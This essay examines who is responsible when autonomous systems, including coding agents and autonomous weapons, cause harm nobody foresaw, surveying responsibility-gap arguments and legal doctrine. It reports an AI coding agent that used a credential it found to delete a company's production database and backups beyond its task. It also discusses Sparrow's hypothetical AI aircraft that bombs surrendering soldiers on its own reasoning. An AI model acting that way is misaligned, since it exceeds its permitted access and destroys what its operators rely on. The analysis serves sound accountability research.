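# Accountability for harm by autonomous systems that no human foresaw

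## What blame requires, and how delegation to machines strains it

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without a human approving each one, as some software agents, driverless cars and weapons do. When such a machine does harm, the people who built it, bought it or switched it on often neither wanted nor foresaw the harm. Moral philosophy and criminal law tie blame to what a person intended, knew or could have foreseen, so philosophers and lawyers dispute who, if anyone, should answer for the harm. The dispute is sharpest over autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

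A small civilian case has most of the same features. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the whole production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, and afterwards some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to pick up cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, where changes are tested away from live data. The agent hit a login problem, found a password in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. Nobody had asked it to do this, but Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* traces the loss to several human choices. Railway gave every password of this type full powers, including this one, which someone had created only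 to manage website domains. Railway also asked for no confirmation before a deletion and kept the backups beside the data. Whoever configured the agent had not required human approval for irreversible commands.

The question "Who is to blame?" can be about responsibility, accountability or liability. People are responsible for an outcome, in the sense that matters for blame, when they can properly be blamed or praised for it. Causing the outcome is not enough. A scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, and drops a tube of poison, causes deaths but doesn't deserve blame for them. Accountability is a duty to explain an outcome and face consequences for it. The founder of PocketOS owed his customers an explanation whether or not he had done anything wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, and it may or may not depend on fault. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard,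 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. In 2024 a tribunal rejected this and ruled that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and was responsible for the answer, though nobody at the airline had chosen to mislead anyone. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) points out that criminal law stays closer to moral blame than civil law does, because a lack of moral fault tends to protect a defendant from conviction, while a civil court can sometimes order payment without fault.

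### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that a person had enough influence over the outcome. On one standard account, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this means the person could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might result.

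A companion entry, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John controlled his own finger, so the question is what he was aware of. The condition concerns whether he knew that the button started the treadmill and that Mary was on it, whether he realised that the act was wrong, or at least that it had the features that made it wrong, and whether he saw that an injury might follow. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could leave the button alone. If he thought it was a light switch, he did not know that it started the treadmill, and so did not realise that pressing it was wrong or might injure Mary.

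Philosophers disagree about how exact the foresight must be. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could result, so John must have thought that Mary might break an arm. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only the general belief that someone might get hurt. The difference matters little in the treadmill case but much more with machines, because someone who gives a coding agent access to a company's files may well expect it to break something eventually without ever having thought that it could wipe the backups.

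Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the instruction booklet on his first day at work, or walked past a warning sign, most philosophers would trace his blame for the injury back to that earlier failure. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a failure a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. But the earlier act must itself deserve blame. If blame requires awareness, John must have been aware, when he threw the booklet away, that he was doing wrong and might end up not knowing something important. If he was not, we must look for a still earlier act for which he can be blamed. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen use this regress to argue that much everyday blame is unjustified. Their opponents reply that a belief at the back of the mind is enough, or even just the capacity to have known. The law of negligence is much closer to the opponents' view.

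Control can be traced back in a similar way. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver controls nothing at the moment of the collision but is still responsible, the chapter argues, so people can be responsible for things they have set going and can no longer influence. This conclusion is arguably too broad, because the driver did control the decision to drive. The case supports only the claim that control can come earlier than the harm.

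For machines, the conclusion is similar either way. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that responsibility traces back to the people who decided to delegate, even though they later lose control and knowledge. On Porter's view, they are blameworthy if the delegation served no purpose that justified the risk. The 2025 chapter concedes one exception, that there may still be a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. In such a gap, it seems someone should take the blame for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for it.

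### From purpose to negligence

Criminal lawyers distinguish wrongdoers' states of mind more finely. The state of mind that a crime requires is called its mental element, and the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four such states of mind. A roofer clearing old tiles can illustrate them all.

He acts purposely, or intentionally, if harm is his conscious object, as when he throws a tile at a neighbour he hates. He acts knowingly if he is aware that harm is practically certain, as when he tips a barrowload onto a packed pavement because that is the quickest way to clear the roof. He doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he knows he will. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, for instance by throwing without looking when he knows someone might be in the alley. He acts negligently if he should realise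 that people use the alley but it never occurs to him. For both recklessness and negligence, the code requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small lapse is not enough. It allows absolute liability, which requires none of these mental states, only for minor violations and for offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

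The distinction between purpose and knowledge matters in the ethics of war because the doctrine of double effect can permit causing a foreseen harm where it would forbid intending the same harm. For machines, the distinction between recklessness and negligence may matter more. A reckless person has noticed the risk, unlike a negligent one, so truly unforeseen harm can at most be negligent. International criminal law mostly doesn't cover negligence. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) explains that war crimes require a "willful" act, which courts usually take to mean an intentional or reckless one. If a commander fields an autonomous weapon in good faith and it unexpectedly destroys a hospital, on her reading the commander has committed no crime, and the victims will probably get no compensation.

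### Why a machine's effects escape prediction

Engineers have traditionally certified vehicles by type. They test the first one and, if the factory is sound, assume the thousandth will behave the same way. Porter and colleagues describe how machine learning undermines this approach. Developers use it when they cannot specify the right response to every situation in advance. The machine learns its behaviour from data, and its makers may be unable to explain how it gets from an input to an output. If the machine keeps learning in use, each copy also drifts away from the one that passed the tests.

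The drift is optional, and Crootof lists several ways to contain it, including short deployments, scheduled resets and a ban on learning in the field. The opacity mostly reflects limited effort, since more testing uncovers more of a fixed system's behaviour and better research may explain it. But a camera can deliver more different images than any laboratory could ever try, which for practical purposes puts a limit in principle on what testing alone can reveal.

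The surroundings in which a system is used will also differ from those in the tests. How much this matters depends on the job. Crootof observes that a weapon for use only in outer space, where little varies, would be fairly easy to test, and a mobile weapon on land would not. More testing reduces the uncertainty but cannot remove it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), explains that sensor readings and a generalised target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, trigger the strike. The user therefore cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Even a user who understood the machine perfectly would not know which vehicles will drive past tomorrow. People can still narrow the range of possibilities, since a weapon has far fewer ways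 to go wrong in an hour over empty sea than in a week over a town. The ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration for this reason.

Speed limits people's ability to intervene more than their ability to predict. Nobody at PocketOS could have noticed and stopped the deletion within nine seconds. Designers can usually slow a machine down, and Railway has since added delays before deletions, so this is a limit of effort, or more precisely of how much speed designers are willing to give up. But some machines need speed to do their job. The American Aegis and Phalanx ship defences have a mode that engages incoming missiles on the assumption that the crew is incapacitated, and waiting for approval would make that mode useless.

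Finally, autonomous systems interact with each other, sometimes with unforeseen results. Automated stock trading has produced "flash crashes", and Crootof thinks it nearly impossible to predict how one state's autonomous weapons will interact with those of its allies and enemies. Allies seem to be a different case from enemies, because they could test their systems together. An enemy keeps its designs secret and changes them to cause surprises, so between adversaries the interactions look unpredictable in principle.

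### The event and the rate

Much of this unpredictability concerns particular events. A person who is very bad at foreseeing the event (a particular harm at a particular place and time) can still be very good at foreseeing the rate (the share of uses that will cause harm).

Suppose a weapon misidentifies 1% of its targets, an army uses it 200 times, and the errors are independent. The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.01 = 2. The chance of no errors is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. The chance of five or more is about 5%. Yet on any given launch the weapon has a 99% chance of identifying its target correctly, and nobody can say in advance which launches will produce the errors.

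This calculation depends heavily on errors being independent, but copies of a machine share software, and therefore flaws. In an extreme case, a rare condition, such as an unusual kind of snow, has a 1% chance of lasting through the whole campaign and makes every use fail if it does. The average is still two errors, but now there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 200. A commander who knows only the average error rate does not know whether errors are independent or concentrated like this. She also needs that 1% rate to have been measured in conditions like those she is about to face.

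The officer who orders a single launch takes a 1% risk that the weapon will hit something it should not, far below the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for knowledge. The general who approves 1,000 launches is practically certain that at least one such error will happen, because the chance is above 99.99%. Whether the general acts "knowingly" depends on whether the conduct in question is one launch or the whole programme, and the code's definition does not settle that. Foreseeing a rate of harm does not by itself make someone a criminal. Health officials who approve a vaccine may know that a few people in a million will react badly to it, and hardly anyone blames them, because the risk is worth taking and they have tried to reduce it. People who foresee the rate cannot plead ignorance, so the argument is then about whether the risk was justified. *Moral Responsibility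 and Autonomous Technologies* takes this line with commanders and owners of driverless cars. They cannot know where or when an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are familiar, and a user who has not considered them should have.

### A subordinate, a dog and a mine

People delegated decisions long before there were computers, and whoever or whatever receives a delegated task may act against the delegator's wishes. This raises the question of which older kind of delegation an autonomous weapon most resembles.

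Comparing an autonomous weapon to a subordinate captures its independent action under general orders, but also brings in a forgiving standard. Duck of Minerva's *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons* notes that soldiers must try to tell civilians from combatants but need not succeed every time, whereas a weapon that nobody can control is suspect from the start. The comparison misses what makes the lenient standard tolerable, which is that a soldier has common sense, can refuse an order and can go to prison. Under command responsibility, superiors are liable if they had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Nobody can punish a weapon, and Crootof thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders over acts that they could neither predict nor punish. The 2025 chapter answers with the example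 of an officer who arms a child soldier and surely bears responsibility when the child kills civilians. The example is persuasive about moral responsibility but proves less in law, because using child soldiers is already a war crime and there is no such ban on autonomous weapons.

Crootof finds animals the best analogy in many ways, and Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* makes a similar case for trained marine mammals. A war dog acts on its own, sometimes surprisingly, and cannot form a criminal intention, so handlers rely on long training and limited use. In the Second World War, Russian trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but practised with their own diesel tanks. On the battlefield the dogs followed the familiar smell to the Russian tanks instead of the petrol-driven German ones. The case illustrates what can happen when training does not match use. Unlike one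 dog's mistake, a software error can appear in every copy on the same day, though engineers can also rewrite the software or restrict what it does, which gives them more control than a handler has over an animal. The analogy is also of little help to lawyers, because there is no international law of animal combatants.

The mine is the crudest of these comparisons but in one respect the most exact, because whoever lays it knows roughly where it will explode and not who will set it off or when. Nobody blames the mine. The ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and points out that most states banned anti-personnel mines because their effects were so hard to predict and control. Crootof objects that a definition this broad leaves out what is new, the ability to select targets independently. Her distinction seems right when it comes to what a mine-layer can know. A mine does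 one thing in one place, so the person who lays it can list beforehand everything that is likely to go wrong, but someone who deploys a learning machine may not be able to.

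## The learning machine: Matthias's argument that no one can be blamed

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He thought this belief led people to assume that they could always step in and correct a machine. He granted that people may sooner or later be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. Machines work much faster than the people in charge of them, so people may work out what a machine is doing only after it has finished. Wiener compared this to a car that hits a wall before the driver can react.

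Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. Programs of this kind scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces won and freedom to move. From time to time the program stopped playing and adjusted the weights to fit its record of won and lost games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener expected that people would one day let learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might destroy the country while winning under those rules.

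Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who lost to the checkers program, replied to Wiener that a machine only carries out its programmer's intentions. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

Samuel was right that the program's purpose came from him. He chose the factors, wrote the rule for adjusting the weights and made winning the program's only goal. Even Wiener's war machine fits this view fairly well, because a person would have written the bad scoring rules. But Samuel did not know what moves the program would make. If he had foreseen the ones that beat him, he would have blocked them. He could have worked them out by hand from the weights, given long enough, which is Wiener's point about time. So the purpose of a learning program usually comes from a person, but often nobody knows in detail what the program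 will do. Blame normally requires knowledge as well as control, and it is not obvious who deserves any when only the purpose can be traced to a person.

### Matthias's premises

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, a researcher at the University of Kassel, turned this puzzle into an argument in *The responsibility gap* and gave the gap its name. He begins with things that do not learn. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions mark the border between the two, though everyone knows a candle's instructions without reading them. The user learns from them what the thing will do, and this gives him control over it. Sometimes neither party is at fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames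 her and society bears the loss.

In another version of the case, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses them to judge the ground ahead. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no bad command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias gives similar examples of three other machines. A lift in an office tower adapts to the traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. A program for places without an experienced pathologist wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with lung cancer. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

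His argument can be set out like this:

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a machine that learns in use lacks this control. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not predict what it would do on a given morning.
3. The operator lacks it too. No manual can list what the machine will do, and often nobody is in a position to supervise it. A clinic with a pathologist on hand would not need the cancer program.
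4. So nobody deserves blame for harm that results from what the machine has learned.
5. Some of this harm nevertheless calls for someone to take the blame.
6. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones that people could check cannot do the same jobs.
7. So there is a responsibility gap, and it will widen.

Matthias puts most of his effort into arguing for the second premise. He hardly argues for the fifth, saying only that we must find someone to hold responsible for the wrong diagnoses.

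### What each kind of learning takes away

In a conventional program, a programmer writes every instruction and can read and change any of them, so every error is the programmer's. An expert system applies a long list of if-then rules to a task such as finding faults in a motor. Its author has slightly less control, because they may not know in what order the system will apply the rules, but anyone can still read the rules and correct a bad one.

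With a neural network, the designer loses the ability to read what the machine has learned. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and training adjusts the strengths until the outputs match a set of examples. What the network learns is spread across all the connections, so the designer can test the network but cannot look up what it has learned or, more importantly to Matthias, what it has failed to learn. Since 2004, researchers have found ways to identify some of what a network stores, so the loss is now less complete, but large networks still behave in ways their builders do not expect.

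With reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, the developer no longer delivers a finished product. Matthias has in mind systems that keep learning while in use because conditions keep changing. During a week-long conference on floor 34, for example, idle lifts should wait there, and when it ends they should stop doing so. The system learns this by making mistakes, so the designer has to permit errors. It may be possible to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest average wait, but that doesn't help the executive who is stuck in the meantime. This loss is the easiest to avoid, since a developer can stop the learning before release.

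With a genetic algorithm, the designer no longer writes the solution. To find a route through a maze, the designer chooses an alphabet (here "left" and "right") and a test of success. The computer generates many random strings of turns, discards those that keep hitting walls and recombines the rest until some get through. The designer still decides what a string can contain and what its symbols mean. In genetic programming the designer loses this control too, because what evolves is itself a program. Finally, when software or robots move about on their own, the designer loses sight of them and may learn of a fault only when it is too late to intervene.

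These losses are real, but they affect blame in different ways. Networks and genetic methods mainly reduce what the designer can know, learning during operation reduces her control over when errors happen, and distance reduces her chance to stop them. With nearly every method she still chooses the reward or the test of success, and with all of them someone decides to release the machine. Matthias himself writes that the programmer "transfers" part of her control to the surroundings in which the machine operates, which is an act she can perform carefully or carelessly.

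### Blame for taking the risk

The most natural reply to Matthias is therefore that people deserve blame for the risk they took, even if they could not foresee the event. Porter and the Cambridge handbook chapter argue along these lines, and Matthias anticipated the reply. In one footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. In another he dismisses statistical foresight. He writes that knowing that, say, 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it does not help to answer the question of responsibility.

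The footnote on statistics is probably the weakest step in his argument. We do not usually need anything like a guarantee before we blame people. We blame a drunk driver even though he will most likely get home safely and could not say where a crash would happen.

Matthias's best reply is that this blame is for taking the risk, not for the injury. Suppose that two companies sell the same robot dog with the same precautions, and only one of the dogs ever hurts a child. If the companies deserve blame for the risk, they deserve it equally, despite the injury. If the risk was reasonable, neither deserves blame, even though a child was hurt. The risk taken with the cancer program seems reasonable, because its designers made it err towards false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers, and did so for places where no experienced pathologist was available. So blame for risk-taking narrows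 the responsibility gap by covering careless delegation, which may well account for most real cases, but it doesn't cover harm that follows from a justified risk.

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that what remains is a responsibility gap. They argue that the people who built or approved the machine are indirectly to blame if the risk was unacceptable, and that no one is to blame if it was acceptable. They think the real problem is a lack of control, because a machine may not govern its own behaviour well enough to keep the risk acceptable. The lift's problem would be that nothing stopped it from leaving someone waiting for half an hour, which an engineer could fix by adding a maximum wait. This view is attractive because it directs attention to things people can fix.

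But someone still has to say how much risk is acceptable and find out whether the machine stays within it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make this point against a similar proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Simpson and Müller observe that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the proposal comes close to assuming what it needs to prove, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards for AI. The reply is strong for new kinds of machine but weaker for old ones such as adaptive lifts, because people have run those for decades and presumably know fairly well what a careful manufacturer does.

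### Answering for harm without being at fault

Another possibility is that too many people are responsible. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), starts from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame the driver, but we would think badly of him if he called it bad luck and drove on. Kiener's explanation is that the driver is "strictly" answerable. He caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against, and this is enough to oblige him to answer to the parents, even if he can only say that he did his best and is sorry.

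Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason persists when you fail to act on it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and did not, you now have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had reason not to hit anyone, so after the accident he has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering for it.

When a machine drives, many people are in his position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer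 for the whole crash. So must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. Kiener agrees with Michael Zimmerman that each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. This creates a practical dilemma, because nobody can call all these people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Matthias's definition of responsibility covers more than blame. He counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or if they are proper targets of reactions such as resentment and praise. Kiener agrees that the lorry driver deserves no blame, but his contributors meet the first condition, so it would not be enough for Matthias to object that his argument was about blame. Kiener also argues that once there is a fair system for making people answer, believers in the responsibility gap must explain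 what blame would add. If an inquiry finds a fault, blame can follow then.

This is persuasive for accidents with a few contributors but less so for those with very many. The driver's "I did my best" means something to the parents because he was the one driving, but it might mean very little coming from each of forty engineers. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to take responsibility, which would remove the injustice of singling that person out, but this works only if somebody is willing.

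Trystan Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives a reason why the makers in particular should take responsibility. If a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, and we would find it odd if they merely scolded the child, as a stranger might. Goetze calls the parents "morally entangled" with what the child did, because there is no clear line between their agency and the child's. Developers are entangled with what their machine does in the same way, because they chose the training data and the reward and decided when the training was complete. When the machine causes harm, they may have to apologise, compensate the victims, explain what happened and change the system, even though they are not to blame.

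The weak point is that Goetze measures the strength of the tie by how important the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who lives for her work would then owe more than a cynical colleague who did the same job for the money, which seems backwards. Goetze could reply that the professional role matters, not how anyone feels about it, and he also points out that computing professionals are best placed to anticipate and correct harm. That reply would bring his view quite close to Kiener's.

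### What harm would a gap do?

Kiener and Goetze both allow that sometimes nobody is to blame. Peter Königs asks why this should trouble anyone, which challenges Matthias's fifth premise. When lightning kills a walker, we grieve but do not think that a culprit is missing. We might treat some machine accidents the same way.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who design and run machines have less incentive to be careful if they can expect to escape blame, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation when no one can be blamed. They add that people who cannot direct their anger at a proper target may lose confidence in moral judgement altogether, or look for a scapegoat. Robert Sparrow thinks that in war, a killing for which nobody can answer is wrong for that reason alone.

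The point about compensation is not decisive, because strict liability can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault. The point about incentives is arguably the best answer to Königs, because outsiders often cannot distinguish a developer who could not have foreseen a harm from one who did not try. If "nobody could have predicted it" becomes an accepted excuse, the second developer will use it too. But in a true gap everyone took proper care, so there was no carelessness for blame to discourage. The point about incentives is therefore more a reason to investigate accidents thoroughly than a reason to think that someone is always to blame.

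The two sides may also disagree about what responsibility is. Ann-Katrien Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), trace the quarrel to an older one. Some philosophers think that a person's control and knowledge determine whether she is responsible, and that feelings such as resentment at best track those facts. Others, following Peter Strawson, think that our practices of holding each other responsible determine who is responsible. Matthias belongs with the first group. On his view, a society that started to blame engineers for unforeseeable harm would be making a mistake. On Strawson's view such a change could close the gap, and Oimann and Tollon found no author who both holds that view and believes in the gap. But Strawson's view needs some outside check on our practices, since toddlers would surely not become responsible if most people began to blame them. His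 followers usually answer that blame must also be fitting, but it is hard to say what makes it fitting without bringing back something like control and knowledge.

### Four gaps

For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, arguments like these go wrong partly because "responsibility" covers several things. They distinguish four gaps.

The *culpability gap*, the one Matthias described, arises when somebody acts wrongly or a serious harm occurs, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In a crash of a partly automated car, the driver, the manufacturer, the software supplier and the licensing agency may each truthfully say that they could not have predicted or prevented it.

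The *moral accountability gap* concerns people's duty to explain their actions to each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic network may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis, because neither she nor the network's designers know how it distinguishes the sick from the healthy.

The *public accountability gap* is a similar loss between officials and citizens. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from case workers people could meet to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Some American states used private contractors' systems to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

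The *active responsibility gap* is forward-looking and arises when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their side effects are not her concern. Another is a soldier who knows the law but has had too little training with a new weapon to resist pressure to misuse it.

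Unpredictability directly opens only the culpability gap, because people can be excused for harm they could not foresee. The accountability gaps come mostly from opacity and secrecy, which are different from unpredictability. A roulette wheel is unpredictable, but anyone can explain afterwards what it did. A network that has read millions of scans correctly may be very predictable, although nobody can explain its readings. Contractors who keep their code secret would do so even if it were simple. The active gap comes mainly from training, motives and professional culture, though unpredictability can make it worse if a manager concludes that looking for unforeseeable harms is pointless.

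Even the culpability gap can arise without a learning machine. Large bureaucracies have long caused harm to which many people each contributed a little and for which none seems to deserve blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, Matthias therefore overstated how new the gap is, although machine learning does add a new kind of excuse.

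### The Accountability Horizon theorem

If many hands and learning machines each make blame harder to assign, the combination might make it impossible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that in some organisations it does. They imagine dividing the responsibility for each type of outcome among the people and machines involved, and they propose four axioms that any legitimate division should satisfy:

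- *Attributability*: only those who had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
- *Foreseeability Bound*: nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
- *Non-Vacuity*: at least one share is above some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into crumbs.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to exactly 1.

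They then score each machine's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying two numbers: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A machine that acts outside approval 90% of the time and has beliefs that are 80% independent scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The theorem is about feedback loops that contain both people and machines. For example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, who sends corrections back to the diagnostic program. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop (here 3), and let *A* be the lowest autonomy score among the machines in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. They call the threshold 1 − 1/*n* the Accountability Horizon.

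If only the members of the loop can affect an outcome, then by Attributability nobody outside the loop gets a share of the responsibility. By a lemma, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, because everyone's prediction depends on a machine that is partly unpredictable. By the Foreseeability Bound, each share is then at most 1 − *A*, so the shares add up to at most *n* × (1 − *A*). Completeness requires a total of 1. With *n* = 3 and *A* = 0.7, the total is at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

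This is weak evidence about the world. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented organisations, all of which start on the safe side of the threshold, which is about 0.667 for a loop of three. Their hospital scores 0.175 and their trading firm 0.621, while a government office where officials review everything the AI systems write has no loop. The trading firm exceeds the threshold only when they increase its autonomy. They also generated 3,000 random organisations and found that the unassigned share was positive only above the threshold, but they calculated that share with the formula from the proof, so the result was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that these experiments check the model's consistency and not its fit to real organisations, none of which they measured.

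The mathematics is also flawed, because the axioms conflict even where there is no loop and no autonomous machine. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, killing the stranger. He could have given this outcome a probability of one in six, so the Foreseeability Bound limits his share of the responsibility to one sixth. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, but Attributability gives no one else a share, so five sixths of the responsibility is left unassigned. Adding an idle computer, so that the group includes both humans and machines, does not remove the conflict. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga state that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold and wherever there is no loop. Their proof relies on everyone's foresight adding up to at least 1, which it does not in this case.

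The lemma about foresight has a different fault. It treats being unable to predict a machine's choices as being unable to expect the outcome. For a fully autonomous machine, with *A* = 1, it implies that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome at all. But if such a machine breaks something on nine days out of ten, everyone around it can be 90% confident that it will break something tomorrow, without predicting any of its choices. In an appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a related limit that includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but they leave that probability out of the main lemma. Like Matthias's footnote about lifts, the lemma ignores people's ability to foresee how often harm will occur.

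Few real organisations satisfy the axioms. Courts do not usually limit a defendant's responsibility to the probability that the defendant could have assigned to the harm. Air Canada was fully liable for its chatbot's mistake, although probably nobody at the airline expected that particular mistake. Organisations also do not always divide up a fixed total of responsibility. They write off some losses as accidents, as with the Mars vehicle in the sandstorm. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine in support of Completeness, but it fits better with Kiener's view that several people can each be responsible for the whole.

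The surviving result is modest and has little to do with AI. If each person's share of responsibility can be no larger than their foresight, the shares will sometimes add up to less than the whole. The revolver example suggests that the Foreseeability Bound is the axiom to give up, since a man who knowingly takes a one-in-six chance of killing someone is surely responsible for more than a sixth of the death. Tibebu and Shemtaga prefer to give up the focus on individuals and suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. They note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Something similar already happens when a company pays for a harm that no single employee could have foreseen.

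## Sparrow's robot bomber: must someone be to blame in a just war?

Matthias expected society to live with the responsibility gap because it would not give up learning machines. By contrast, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies should not use a weapon if nobody can fairly take the blame for what it does.

Sparrow asks readers to imagine a pilotless aircraft directed by an advanced AI. It finds a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender, and it bombs them. The aircraft did not malfunction. It identified the men correctly, its orders were clear, and it knew what the bombs would do. It also had reasons for bombing them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted to frighten other enemy troops, or it was avenging robots that the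 enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

Sparrow's aircraft bases its decisions on something like beliefs and desires, and it can revise its beliefs and learn from experience. He does not include "fire and forget" missiles, which he thinks raise no new ethical questions. Weapons in use are not yet as advanced as Sparrow's aircraft. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the weapons used in the autonomous drone attacks reported from Ukraine in the summer of 2026 did not adapt to what they met on the battlefield.

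### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The programmers would deserve blame if they had been careless, but Sparrow argues that they may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes over the responsibility. He adds that a machine that learns may make choices its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

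The commander who ordered the mission looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and we hold him responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks autonomy must be more than unpredictability, because armies want autonomous weapons that they expect to be more reliable than artillery. The commander's orders influence the machine's choices but don't determine them. The more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander, and at some point it is not fair at all.

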